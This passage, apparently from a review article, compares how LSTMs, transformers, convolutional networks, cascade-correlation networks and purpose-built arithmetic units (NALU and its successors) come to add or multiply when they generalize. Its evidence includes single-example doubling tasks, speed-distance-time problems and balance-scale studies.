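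The transformers and convolutional networks again repeated the training output in more than 90 percent of runs at every length. The LSTMs moved from repeating to counting as l grew. None of them counted perfectly at l = 10, but at l = 40 all 100 runs without attention and 99 with attention did. At l = 20, only 7 percent of the LSTMs without attention counted perfectly, but their description length was much lower for counting (2.49 nats) than for the constant rule (55.67 nats). Most of these networks were close to counting but made an error on at least one of the 21 test lengths, which cannot be seen from FPA alone.

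Part of the improvement with l may come from the design of the test. The window always extends ten letters to either side of the training length, so it runs from 0 to 20 letters when l = 10 but only from 30 to 50 when l = 40, which makes the test relatively easier for the longer training example. This difference in difficulty can't explain the switch from adding to doubling, because in that comparison the two rules differ by at most three letters whatever l is.

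*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) tested counting with far more training data. Networks learned to output a running count for up to 50 items and were tested on 51 to 100. LSTMs did this perfectly with a single layer. Transformers failed completely on the larger counts, even when the training data included the number words up to 100 recited in order. When each training count began at a random number instead of 1, a four-layer transformer with rotary position codes, which represent the distance between symbols, reached about 99 percent. It failed again once the test strings were four times the training length. Chang and Bisk reported the best of five runs, so these figures show how well a network can do, while FPA shows how often it does so. Still, the difference between LSTMs and transformers in counting clearly isn't limited to training on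 a single example.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni also ran a version of the doubling task in which the output is three times as long as the input. Four straight-line rules with whole-number slopes fit a pair (l, 3l):

- the constant rule, 3l;
- the additive rule, m + 2l;
- a mixed rule, 2m + l;
- the multiplicative rule, 3m.

| l | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | additive 0.49 | constant 0.64 |
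| 10 | mixed 0.92 | mixed 0.45, multiplicative 0.49 |
| 15 | mixed 0.13, multiplicative 0.45 | mixed 0.14, multiplicative 0.76 |
| 20 | multiplicative 0.78 | mixed 0.19, multiplicative 0.62 |

The table lists the main FPA values. At l = 10, 92 percent of the LSTMs without attention followed the mixed rule, which keeps neither the difference nor the ratio. Given 12 letters, they produced 34, whereas adding would give 32 and tripling 36. If the researchers had looked only for adding and tripling, both scores would have been zero and the networks' behaviour would have seemed erratic.

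The figures with attention for the two longer examples come from fewer networks, because only 51 percent of runs learned the training example at l = 15 and 21 percent at l = 20. The scores must be shares of the successful runs, since 0.19 and 0.62 add up to far more than 0.21, so 0.62 corresponds to about 13 networks. The transformers and convolutional networks repeated the training output here too, in at least 97 percent of runs.

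### Why the length of the example might matter

Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that LSTMs switch to multiplication to avoid adding very large numbers. This is somewhat appealing in terms of description length. A program for the additive rule has to contain the number l, and one for the constant rule has to contain 2l, but the doubling program, "write two letters for each letter read", contains no number that depends on the example, so only it stays the same size as l grows. However, writing 20 in binary takes just one more digit than writing 10, which seems a small difference to explain a switch from 95 percent adding to 94 percent doubling. The transformers and convolutional networks didn't switch at all, so if the size of the numbers does explain the result, it must be because of how an LSTM represents them.

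A longer example also provides more training signal, because the decoder learns to predict every output symbol, including the end marker. It gets 21 predictions from the pair with l = 10 and 41 from the pair with l = 20. The LSTM also has to retain information over more steps. The experiment changes all of these together, so it shows that length matters but not which effect of length is responsible.

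Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect of size in *Identity Crisis*, an earlier study of images that inspired Kharitonov and Chaabouni's design. Zhang's team trained networks to reproduce their input, using a single picture of a handwritten 7. A network could fit this example by copying any input or by always drawing the 7. To see which it did, the researchers gave it other images and measured how strongly its output correlated with the input and with the 7.

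Convolutional networks with up to five layers copied new images fairly accurately after this one example. Networks with 20 layers output the 7 whatever the input was, and those of intermediate depth produced something like outlines. When the researchers shrank the training image, networks of the same depth moved towards the constant rule, as the LSTMs did with shorter strings.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of image size to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter to every patch of an image, so a single image supplies many small training examples. For a one-layer network, they proved that the possible error shrinks as the number of independent patches grows. Adding a blank border doesn't help, because blank patches provide no new constraints. This explanation applies only loosely to the strings, because twenty a's contain hardly any patches that ten a's do not,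 although an LSTM's memory can be in a different state after each letter.

The fully connected networks in the same study, in which every unit receives the whole image, had other biases. Zhang and colleagues worked out that, after a single example, a one-layer network splits a new image into a part that resembles the training image, which it reproduces, and a remainder, which its random starting weights turn into noise. Deeper networks tended towards the constant rule, even without ReLU units. Without those units, a deep network can represent exactly the same functions as a single layer, so the extra layers must have changed which function training reaches.

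After training on 60,000 digits in the same study, a 20-layer convolutional network copied even images that weren't digits reasonably well, so more data did overcome its constant rule. Fully connected networks with one and ten layers reproduced digits but still failed on other images. Copying is both "add zero" and "multiply by one", so none of these results show whether the networks add or multiply.

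In the string task, the constant rule may also come from learning to predict an end marker. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* compared networks that learn to do this with otherwise identical networks that don't.

That 2020 study covered three tasks and made every network continue its output until it reached the correct length. The networks trained to predict the end marker did worse on outputs longer than those in training, and their internal states tracked output length in a way that didn't carry over to longer outputs. A network that tracks the length of its own output could learn to stop after 2l letters without using the input. Kharitonov and Chaabouni didn't test this, and their task offers no simple way to test it, because without the end marker there would be nothing to score.

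### Network size and dropout

Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the number of layers, the number of units and the size of the symbol representations across all their tasks, and found only 3 switches of preference in 136 settings. This overall rate understates how often the LSTMs switched in the doubling task, because it includes two tasks unrelated to adding and multiplying strings, and also the transformers and convolutional networks, which never departed from the constant rule in the doubling task. Two of the three switches occurred among the LSTMs in the doubling task, and both went from doubling to adding.

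The next table gives the LSTMs' FPA at l = 20 for the additive, multiplicative and constant rules, in that order. The standard settings have 100 runs and the others 20.

| Setting | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (1 layer, 512 units, dropout 0.5) | 0.00, 0.94, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.98, 0.00 |
| 3 layers | 0.15, 0.20, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.20, 0.00 |
| 10 layers | 0.28, 0.00, 0.33 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.28 |
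| 128 units | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 1,024 units | 0.25, 0.75, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| 256 numbers per symbol | 0.05, 0.84, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Dropout 0.2 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.53, 0.18 |
| No dropout | 0.25, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.11, 0.58 |

The researchers tried twelve changes of size on the two LSTMs in this task, including a further setting with 64 numbers per symbol. Doubling still had a significantly shorter description length than the other rules in six of them. Adding had a shorter one than doubling in two, and no rule was significantly ahead in the remaining four. With 128 units and no attention, no run followed any rule perfectly, but the description length was 7.56 nats for adding and 19.66 for doubling, so the smaller network had shifted toward adding.

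Dropout, which isn't among the 136 settings, had a large effect. When trained without it, the LSTM without attention had a significant preference for adding at l = 20, the length at which 94 percent of the standard networks doubled. More than half the runs of the LSTM with attention, also trained without dropout, repeated the training output. Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that less dropout makes memorising the output more likely, which fits the LSTM with attention better than the one without. The finding that LSTMs double at 20 letters therefore applies to particular LSTMs with heavy dropout, and the experiment doesn't show that networks in general add or multiply.

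With plain gradient descent in place of Adam, the LSTMs learned the training example in no more than 70 percent of runs. The transformers and convolutional networks still learned it and repeated it. A transformer variant that shares its weights between encoder and decoder, and so resembles the decoder-only design of language models, did the same, following the constant rule in all 20 runs.

### The range of the test and the number of examples

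The test lengths are all close to the training length. At l = 20 they run from 17 to 23, and a network could double in that range without doubling anywhere else. For example, the rule m²/20 + 20, rounded to the nearest whole number, gives 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 44 and 46 letters for the seven test lengths, the same as doubling. A network following it would get a perfect score, but for an input of 40 letters it would produce 100 instead of 80. The test couldn't have distinguished this rule from doubling, though nothing suggests that the LSTMs learned it.

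The doubling task always uses one training example. Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the number of examples in a different task, which involves tripling. The network learns to write a specific output symbol for each of 40 input symbols, and to write it three times when the input includes the word "thrice". Training pairs "thrice" with only some of the input symbols, and the test pairs it with the rest. In the test, the network can write the output symbol three times, or ignore "thrice" and write it once.

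With 6 examples of "thrice", none of the convolutional networks tripled every new symbol. The share that did rose to 13 percent with 24 examples and 75 percent with 36. Part of the increase comes from the shorter test, since 36 examples leave only four symbols to get right. In a larger version with 1,000 symbols, the researchers corrected for this by dividing the description length by the number of remaining examples. The convolutional network's description length per remaining example was almost zero after 20 examples of "thrice", while the LSTM without attention needed more than 600 examples to reach that level. The transformer improved only slightly. The convolutional networks that always repeated their output in the doubling task can therefore learn to triple, although here they only had to apply the operation to new symbols, not to new lengths.

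The third of the three switches occurred in the version with 40 symbols. Transformers with 16 numbers per symbol had a shorter description length for ignoring "thrice" than for tripling, but this reversed with 256 numbers per symbol. Still, only 10 percent of the Transformers with 256 numbers per symbol tripled every new symbol.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the online code to predict when more data will change a network's rule. In their theory, the total code length for a rule is the length of its description plus N times its average excess code length per example, where N is the number of examples. A simple shortcut that is sometimes wrong can have the shortest total when N is small. Its errors add up as N grows, and eventually a more complex and more accurate rule has a shorter total. In their experiments on handwritten digits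 with added colours and watermarks, the features networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the order the theory predicted.

This theory predicts that adding copies of a single doubling pair changes nothing, because all three rules fit the pair without error and differ only in description length. If a second pair of a different length were added, two of the three rules would make errors and be penalized for them. Kharitonov and Chaabouni didn't include such a pair in the doubling task, so their results don't show whether a transformer that had seen both 10 letters become 20 and 20 letters become 40 would double an input of 23.

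## Speed problems and the balance scale

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's single training pair fit both doubling and adding. But networks can also learn additive rules when trained on many examples that distinguish adding from multiplying. In *A Connectionist Model of the Development of Velocity, Time, and Distance Concepts*, Buckingham and Shultz (1994) trained networks on a complete table of speed, time and distance problems. For part of the training, the networks' answers to speed problems were closer to distance minus time than to distance divided by time.

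"Additive" has a slightly different meaning in this work. In the single-pair case, the additive rule adds a fixed number to one input. Here, an additive rule adds two inputs or subtracts one from the other, as in v = d − t, where v is speed, d is distance and t is time. A multiplicative rule multiplies or divides them, as in v = d/t. An identity rule copies one input and ignores the other, as in v = d.

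Buckingham and Shultz wanted to reproduce how children's answers change with age. In experiments the psychologist Friedrich Wilkening published in 1981, five-year-olds' estimates of time fitted distance minus speed (t = d − v), while ten-year-olds and adults divided distance by speed. When estimating speed, the five-year-olds relied on distance alone, and even the adults subtracted time from distance instead of dividing.

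### How cascade-correlation grows a network

Most training methods adjust the weights of a network of fixed size. Cascade-correlation, which Fahlman and Lebiere introduced in 1990, also determines how many units the network has. It starts with the inputs connected directly to the output, then adds hidden units between them one at a time. Training alternates between an output phase and an input phase.

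In the output phase, the program adjusts only the weights that lead into the output, until the squared error stops falling. In the input phase, it creates a pool of candidate hidden units and connects each one to the inputs and to any hidden units already in place. It then trains those connections so that the candidate's activity varies with the error that remains. Shultz, Rivest and colleagues, in *Knowledge-based Learning with KBCC*, give a formula for the score, which for a single candidate unit is

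G = Σₒ Cov(V, Eₒ)² / Σₒ Σₚ Eₒₚ²

Here V is the candidate's activity, Eₒ is the network's error at output o, and p indexes the training examples. A candidate scores well if it is active where the network's answers are too low and inactive where they are too high, or the reverse. The program installs the candidate with the highest score, discards the others and returns to the output phase.

Without hidden units, the network can only add separate contributions from its inputs. Each new hidden unit lets it combine inputs in another way, so its behaviour can change abruptly when one is added.

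### From v = d to v = d/t

The networks had three groups of five inputs, for distance, time and speed, and one output. In a speed problem with a distance of 4 and a time of 2, the fourth distance input and the second time input were on, every other input was off, and the correct output was 2. This coding didn't include the order of the numbers, so the network had to learn that 4 is more than 3. The two given values in each problem ran from 1 to 5, giving 25 problems of each kind and 75 in total. Buckingham and Shultz divided the correct distances by five to give them the same range as the other answers.

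The researchers trained 30 networks on all 75 problems for up to 1,500 epochs, or passes through the training set. Every fifth epoch, they correlated each network's answers with the predictions of several rules. A rule counted as the network's current rule if it correlated positively with the answers, explained more than half of their variation (r² above 0.50), and explained more than any other rule did.

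All 30 networks went through much the same sequence. The table gives the average epoch at which each stage began.

| Problem | Identity rule | Additive rule | Multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7 (v = d) | 61 (v = d − t) | 150 (v = d/t) |
| Time | 7 (t = d) | 61 (t = d − v) | 151 (t = d/v) |
| Distance | none | 71 (d = t + v) | 249 (d = vt) |

The networks went through the identity stages before they had any hidden units, and the additive stages after they added the first one. They began to divide in the speed and time problems after the second hidden unit, and to multiply in the distance problems after the third or fourth. *The developmental course of distance, time, and velocity concepts* (Buckingham and Shultz, 2000), a longer account, reports the same order of rules.

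Buckingham and Shultz attribute the identity stages to the use of one network for three tasks. A longer time should lower the answer to a speed problem but raise the answer to a distance problem. Without hidden units, the same weights have to serve both tasks, so the two effects largely cancel. The speed inputs have similarly conflicting effects, whereas a greater distance raises the answer wherever distance is given. A least-squares calculation for the 75 problems supports this explanation. In the best possible network without hidden units, the answers to the speed problems match v = d with an r² of 0.92, close to the average peak of just over 0.90 for the identity rules in the actual networks.

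The first hidden unit resolves part of the conflict. In a network whose weights the researchers examined, the weights from the time and speed inputs to this unit had one sign, and those from the distance inputs had the opposite sign. The unit therefore computed something like t + v in distance problems and something like d − t or d − v in the other problems.

The additive stage is less clear-cut than it sounds. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so a network can match v = d − t without producing the negative speeds this formula gives when time exceeds distance. The additive and correct rules also give strongly correlated answers within this range, so a network can be close to both at once. Over the 25 speed problems, d − t explains 76 percent of the variation in the correct answers, and over the 25 distance problems, v + t explains 90 percent.

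A network without hidden units can only add one contribution for distance to another for time. When such a network is trained on the speed problems alone, its answers at best fit match d/t (r² = 0.875) only slightly better than d − t (r² = 0.871). By Buckingham and Shultz's criterion, it would count as multiplicative, although it can't multiply or divide.

In the actual networks, the additive rules explained at most a little over 80 percent of the variation. The multiplicative rules eventually reached an r² of 1.00, so the networks clearly ended up following them. The overlap also helps explain why the additive stage lasted about 165 epochs for distance but only 78 for speed and time. Adding approximates multiplying better than subtracting approximates dividing, so it leaves less error for training to correct.

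The test problems were the same 75 that the networks had trained on. A perfect score therefore shows that a network had learned the table, not that it could handle a distance of 6 or 2.5, for which it had no input. The result describes the order in which rules appear during training and isn't evidence of extrapolation.

### Unreliable data and the additive rule

In Wilkening's speed task, people had to remember the time, while in the time task the information they needed was in view. To imitate this difference, Buckingham and Shultz trained another 30 networks with unreliable time inputs in the speed problems. The time a network received was one step from the true time in 34 percent of cases, two steps away in 13 percent, and further off in a few more. The correct answers were still based on the true time.

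Eleven of the 30 networks never progressed from subtraction to division in the speed problems. The other 19 took an average of 711 epochs to do so, and many of them went back to subtracting, some permanently. All 30 still learned to divide in the time problems and to multiply in the distance problems.

The errors slowed the networks down and also changed which answers were best. If the recorded time is 1, the true time may well have been 2 or 3, so the best guess for the speed is lower than d/1. If the recorded time is 5, the best guess is higher than d/5. This flattens the curve that division would produce. With the error rates that Buckingham and Shultz describe, the best possible answers match d − t with an r² of about 0.88, up from 0.76 with reliable inputs. They match d/t with an r² of about 0.93. Subtraction therefore described the data nearly as well as division, so a network that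 kept subtracting lost little accuracy.

### Fixed networks skip the additive stage

The additive stage might have come from the problems themselves or from the way cascade-correlation builds a network. To find out which, Buckingham and Shultz (1996), in *Computational Power and Realistic Cognitive Development*, used the same 75 problems with fixed-size networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. They tried four architectures, with 180 networks of each, and varied the step size and the momentum, which carries part of one weight change into the next.

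| Hidden units | Subtracted for both speed and time | Divided for both speed and time | Multiplied for distance | Went through every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 in one layer | 13 | most | 166 | 5 |
| 3 in one layer | 4 | 180 | 179 | 3 |
| 2 in each of two layers | 6 | 172 | 174 | 1 |

Most networks with one hidden unit never got past the identity rules for speed and time. Networks with more units usually went straight from those rules to division. Additive answers were more common in the distance problems, where 94 of the networks with two units in one layer, and 69 of those with three, added before they multiplied.

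Cascade-correlation also connects inputs directly to the output, bypassing the hidden units, so Buckingham and Shultz trained 20 more networks with two hidden units and direct connections. All 20 ended up with multiplicative rules for every kind of problem, and 14 went straight from the identity rules to division. The direct connections were therefore not enough to produce the additive stage.

The difference probably arises because a fixed network can adjust all its hidden units at once. A cascade-correlation network has only one hidden unit until the error stops falling, and its best solution with that unit looks additive. Some of the fixed networks may also have passed through an additive phase too quickly for it to count, since the researchers in this study recorded a stage only after a rule had led in four consecutive checks, five epochs apart.

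Buckingham and Shultz wanted to model children, so they regarded the missing stages as a failure of the fixed networks. The same result also means that a network doesn't have to go through an additive stage. With reliable inputs and enough hidden units, nearly every network learned to multiply and divide, whether or not it had added and subtracted first.

### Where comparing sums fails on the balance scale

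On balance-scale problems, a network that compares sums of weight and distance can appear to compare their products, even at the end of training. The scale is a beam with pegs at equal distances on either side of its pivot. An experimenter puts some weights on one peg on each side, and a child predicts which side will drop or whether the beam will balance. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products, called torques.

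Robert Siegler, who made the balance scale task standard in 1976, described four stages. Children first go by weight alone, then use distance when the weights are equal. In the third stage they consider both but guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. In the fourth they answer most problems correctly.

With up to five weights and five pegs on each side, there are 5⁴ = 625 problems. In 425 of them, weight and distance don't favor opposite sides, and comparing sums gives the same answer as comparing products. The other 200 are conflict problems, with more weight on one side and more distance on the other. Comparing sums gives the right answer for 148 of these. The remaining 52 require the product, so the sum rule answers 573 of the 625 problems correctly, about 92 percent.

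One of the 52 has 3 weights at distance 2 on the left and 4 weights at distance 1 on the right. Adding weight and distance gives 3 + 2 = 5 on the left and 4 + 1 = 5 on the right, which predicts a balance. Multiplying them gives 3 × 2 = 6 on the left and 4 × 1 = 4 on the right, so the left side drops.

The sum rule's 52 mistakes are small. In 40 of them, it predicts a balance when one side drops, as in the example. In 4, it predicts a drop when the beam balances. It picks the wrong side in only 8, such as 5 weights at distance 1 (sum 6, product 5) against 3 weights at distance 2 (sum 5, product 6). The two products never differ by more than 4 in these problems, but they can differ by as much as 24 across all 625.

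### The dispute over what the networks had learned

In *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) trained cascade-correlation networks on this task, and the networks passed through all four stages. James McClelland's earlier network, which had a fixed size, had not reached the fourth stage reliably.

To be counted as reaching the fourth stage, a network had to answer 20 of 24 test problems correctly. The test had four problems of each of six types, and half were conflict problems. This criterion does not distinguish learners that compare sums from learners that compare products. If the problems are drawn evenly within each type and each level of torque difference, a learner that always compares sums gets about 22 of the 24 right on average, which is enough to pass.

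In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007) analyzed the answers of their own cascade-correlation networks using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups test-takers by their patterns of answers. The results strongly suggested that the networks had not mastered torque, so a network scored as mature might only be adding. Some networks also followed rules that nobody had seen in people.

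The first reply dealt mainly with the unfamiliar rules. In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) argued that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable groups, which researchers should discount. They only conjectured that simple extensions of the model should be able to reach the correct torque rule. The critics, van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen, didn't accept the statistical argument. They replied in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* that the older scoring method is itself close to a very restricted form of latent class analysis.

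The statistical dispute matters less for determining whether a learner adds or multiplies, because the 52 torque problems can test that directly. A learner that compares sums gets all of them wrong. Later work from Shultz's group adopted this test.

### Adding a product rule and 25 torque problems

In *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, Dandurand and Shultz (2009) built 20 systems, each made of several networks. One network in each system learned from examples alone, using a version of cascade-correlation that can add a new unit either to the latest hidden layer or in a new layer above it. This network had four inputs, the weight and distance on each side of the scale.

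The network's training began with 100 problems, and the researchers added another in each epoch of the output phase. They chose problems with equal distances on both sides 90 percent of the time because they assumed that children rarely meet scales on which distance varies. As a result, about one training example in a hundred would be a torque problem, compared with one in twelve if all 625 problems were equally likely.

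On average, these networks were in the first stage at epoch 25, the second from about epoch 75 to 150, and the third from about epoch 200. Dandurand and Shultz deliberately stopped training early, shortly after epoch 350. By then the networks did well on the 148 conflict problems that can be solved by comparing sums and badly on the torque problems. This result fits an additive rule, but it doesn't rule out that the networks would have learned to compare products with more training.

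The researchers then trained a second network in each system. It started from the first network's training problems plus 25 torque problems chosen at random from the 52. It also used knowledge-based cascade-correlation (KBCC), which can recruit whole networks or mathematical functions as well as single units. Its pool of candidates included copies of this function:

TR = 1/(1 + e^(−4·TD)) − 0.5, where TD = (right weight × right distance) − (left weight × left distance)

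TR is close to 0.5 if the right side has the larger torque, close to −0.5 if the left side does, and exactly 0 if they are equal. For the example with products of 6 and 4, TD is −2 and TR is about −0.4997, almost exactly one of the two values the network had to output for "left side drops". Dandurand and Shultz compare this to a science teacher explaining torque.

The network still had to learn which input belonged in which place in the formula, because KBCC connects a recruited function to the inputs through weights that start out random. The multiplication itself was fixed, unlike in arithmetic modules that learn their weights by gradient descent.

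A third network estimated how reliable the first one was on each problem. If this confidence was below 0.95, the system used the answer from the network with the torque rule. The complete systems correctly answered over 90 percent of the 27 remaining torque problems. The network trained on examples alone supplied the answer for only 9 percent of them, so nearly all of the success came from the network with the torque rule. The confidence network also received the size of the torque difference as an input, so the researchers had supplied the product in two places.

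Those 27 problems were also similar to the training problems. Swapping left and right, or weights and distances, turns a torque problem into another with the same two products, so the problems come in groups of four. For example, 3 weights at distance 2 against 4 at distance 1 has the same products as 2 weights at distance 3 against 1 at distance 4. When 25 of the 52 problems are chosen at random for training, about seven in eight of the others have at least one member of their group in the training set. The networks did not have these symmetries built in, so the test still required some generalization, but only within the same small range of weights and distances.

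The experiment shows that a system with the product rule and 25 torque problems can succeed. It can't show which of the two was responsible, because the second network received both at once. Testing each one alone would have separated their effects.

### Learning torque from examples alone

An earlier study partly fills this gap. Shultz, Rivest and colleagues (2007), in *Could knowledge-based neural learning be useful in developmental robotics?*, trained ordinary cascade-correlation networks, which recruit only single units, and networks with an injected torque function. According to Dandurand and Shultz, the ordinary networks learned a genuine torque rule from examples alone if training was long enough and included enough torque problems, though they don't say how many were enough. The networks with the injected function did better, particularly in moving from the third stage to the fourth,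 but they too needed torque problems in training.

A supplied product rule was therefore helpful but not necessary. Training included torque problems in both cases, which makes sense because a network that compares sums makes errors only on those problems. However, neither kind of network in the 2007 study went through the first three stages that children do, which made them less realistic as models of children's development. Those stages depended on training in which torque problems were very rare.

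Examples cannot always replace a supplied function. Shultz and colleagues also describe networks that learned to tell prime numbers from composite ones. These networks classified new numbers almost perfectly when the candidate pool included networks for dividing by particular numbers. Without those division networks, they learned the training examples perfectly but did worse on new numbers than always guessing "composite", which was right 81 percent of the time.

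In *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale Task*, Dawson and Zimmerman (2003) had already trained a fixed-size network with four hidden units to solve the whole balance scale task. They trained it on all 625 problems in equal proportion, and after 4,120 epochs it answered every one correctly, including the 52 torque problems. Training on every problem left none for testing generalization, so they examined the network's internal structure instead.

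The hidden units could only add the signals from their inputs before applying a bell-shaped response curve. For each unit, Dawson and Zimmerman correlated this total with the difference between the two sums and with the difference between the two products. In three of the four units, the size of the correlation was 0.97 for the sums and 0.92 for the products. In the fourth, it was 0.92 for the sums and 0.87 for the products. Dawson and Zimmerman concluded that the units computed an additive rule, and that this rule could solve every problem in the training set.

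But comparing weight plus distance can't be the whole explanation, because it fails on 52 of those problems. Each additional weight and each peg had its own connection to the network, so a unit could treat the step from 1 to 2 differently from the step from 4 to 5. If the contributions of weight and distance followed logarithms, adding them would amount to multiplying, since log w + log d = log(wd). For 3 weights at distance 2, the logarithms add up to 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. For 4 weights at distance 1 on the other side, they add up to 1.39 + 0 = 1.39, so the side with 3 weights correctly drops.

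The reported correlations fit this explanation well. Over the 625 problems, the difference between sums of logarithms has a correlation of 0.97 with the difference between plain sums and 0.92 with the difference between products. Dawson and Zimmerman found the same values in three of their units. A unit that used plain sums would have had correlations of 1.00 and 0.95. Other curved scales could produce similar numbers, so the match doesn't prove that the network had learned logarithms, but it does show that a network whose hidden units add their inputs may still be comparing products. The same coding limits this solution to five weights and five pegs, because the network has no input for a sixth.

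## Networks with built-in addition and multiplication units

A network can receive each number as a single quantity, rather than through a separate input for every weight and peg, and can have addition and multiplication built into its units. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) proposed such units after finding that ordinary networks fail outside the training range even on y = x.

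They trained networks with three hidden layers of eight units each to return their input unchanged. The training inputs ran from −5 to 5, and the test used every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. The networks differed only in their activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its output. The table gives the average error over 100 networks for some of these functions.

| Activation function | Shape | Average error |
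|---|---|---|
| ReLU6 (ReLU with a ceiling of 6) | flat at both ends | 494.59 |
| Tanh | flat at both ends | 493.65 |
| ReLU | flat on one side, straight on the other | 83.63 |
| Softplus (a smooth ReLU) | nearly the same as ReLU | 37.60 |
| PReLU (ReLU with a learned slope for negative input) | straight on both sides, with a bend | 14.66 |
| None | straight | below 0.0001 |

Always answering 0 gives an error of about 500. A function that is right from −5 to 5 and flat beyond gives an error of 495, so the tanh and ReLU6 networks must have levelled off almost as soon as they left the training range. ReLU networks continue in a straight line, and an error of 84 means their slopes were off by about 17 percent on average. The average doesn't show whether most slopes were slightly wrong or a few were badly wrong. Like the copying tasks, this test can't show whether a network is adding or multiplying.

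### Weights, logarithms and a gate

The simpler of the two units is the neural accumulator, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs with no offset and no activation function. Each weight is

W = tanh(Ŵ) · σ(M̂)

where training adjusts Ŵ and M̂, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. Tanh runs from −1 to 1, so W does too. Both curves are nearly flat at their ends, which is meant to make weights settle near −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it and 0 ignores it.

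The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) has a second path for multiplication. This path takes the logarithm of each input's size, forms a weighted sum with the same weights, and applies the exponential function:

m = exp(Σ Wᵢ log(|xᵢ| + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when an input is zero. Suppose the inputs are 3, 4 and 7 and the weights are 1, 1 and 0. The logarithms of 3 and 4 are 1.099 and 1.386, which add up to 2.485, and exp(2.485) is 12, or 3 × 4. With weights of 1, −1 and 0, the sum is −0.288 and the output is 0.75, or 3 ÷ 4.

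The weights have to be very close to whole numbers for this to extrapolate. If both are 0.9 instead of 1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 9.4 instead of 12, an error of 22 percent. The inputs 30 and 40 give 591 instead of 1,200, an error of 51 percent.

A gate then combines the sum a with the product m:

y = g·a + (1 − g)·m, where g = σ(Σ Gᵢxᵢ)

When g is close to 1, the unit adds or subtracts, and when g is close to 0, it multiplies or divides. Training adjusts the weights G along with the other weights.

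### Errors inside and outside the training range

In the main test, each example was a list of 100 numbers. The network had to find two fixed groups in the list, sum each group to get a and b, and combine them. In the extrapolation test, at least one of a, b and the result was larger than anything in training. Each table cell gives the error inside the training range, then the error outside it, on a scale where an untrained network scores 100.

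| Target | ReLU6 | ReLU | Accumulator | NALU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.2, 42.6 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| a − b | 0.0, 29.0 | 0.2, 14.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| a × b | 3.2, 10.1 | 2.6, 5.0 | 21.4, 33.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| a ÷ b | 4.2, 37.2 | 10.5, 17.5 | 37.1, 61.3 | 5.3, 0.7 |

Trask and colleagues used ReLU6 as their main comparison because it did best inside the training range. But its output is capped at 6, which makes it a poor choice for larger numbers, and plain ReLU networks extrapolated addition with an error that also rounds to zero. The NALU has a much clearer advantage on products, but the comparison somewhat overstates this advantage because every network had only two hidden units. That is very few for an ordinary network, which has to approximate a product with straight pieces.

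The NALU's squared error on division rises from 0.06 inside the training range to 0.29 outside it. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, explain that the NALU appears to divide better outside the range because its error is scaled against that of an untrained network, which rises far more, from 1.2 to 41.6.

The accumulator helped less inside a larger network. Trask's team trained agents to reach a square at an instructed time, between 5 and 12 steps after the start. When told to arrive later, an agent without an accumulator still arrived at step 12. An agent with one did well up to 19 steps but never arrived when the instructed time was above 20. The researchers suspect that it still relied partly on its LSTM to represent the number.

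### Separate units for adding and multiplying

The logarithm path discards signs, so it multiplies −3 and 4 to get 12 and can never produce a negative output. Inputs near zero also make training difficult. A weight of −1 turns an input of 0.001 into about 1,000, so a small change in a weight can produce a very large error.

Madsen and Johansen replaced the two paths with separate units. Their neural addition unit is a weighted sum whose weights they clip to the range from −1 to 1. Partway through training, they phase in a penalty that grows with a weight's distance from the nearest whole number. Their neural multiplication unit does without logarithms:

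m = Π (Wᵢxᵢ + 1 − Wᵢ), with each Wᵢ between 0 and 1

A weight of 1 sets the factor to xᵢ, and a weight of 0 sets it to 1, which leaves the product unchanged. With both weights at 1, the inputs −3 and 4 now give −12.

They tested these units on the task with two groups of numbers, drawing inputs from 1 to 2 for training and from 2 to 6 for the test. A run counted as a success only if its test error was below that of a nearly perfect solution with weights off by 0.00001. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that succeeded.

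| Operation | NALU | Linear network | ReLU network | New units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14 | 100 | 62 | 100 |
| Subtraction | 14 | 7 | 0 | 100 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Division | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This criterion is far stricter than the earlier scale. An error that rounds to 0.0 on that scale can still be too large to pass this criterion. The new units in the table are two addition units for sums and differences, and an addition unit followed by a multiplication unit for products.

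Ruling out division made multiplication easier to learn. An accumulator followed by the original logarithm path found the product in 31 percent of runs. When Madsen and Johansen restricted that path's weights to between 0 and 1, so that it couldn't divide, it succeeded in every run. The restricted path still became unreliable with more hidden units, but the new multiplication unit handled them much better.

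These units suit targets like torque, which is weight times distance. A multiplication unit with a connection weight of 1 on each input computes torque for numbers of any size. The multiplication is built in, as it was in the balance-scale systems that were given the product rule.

Training can still find an unintended solution. When Madsen and Johansen attached multiplication units to a network that reads handwritten digits, the combined network could represent a 9 as 81 and still get 9 by giving it a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. They added another penalty to prevent this.

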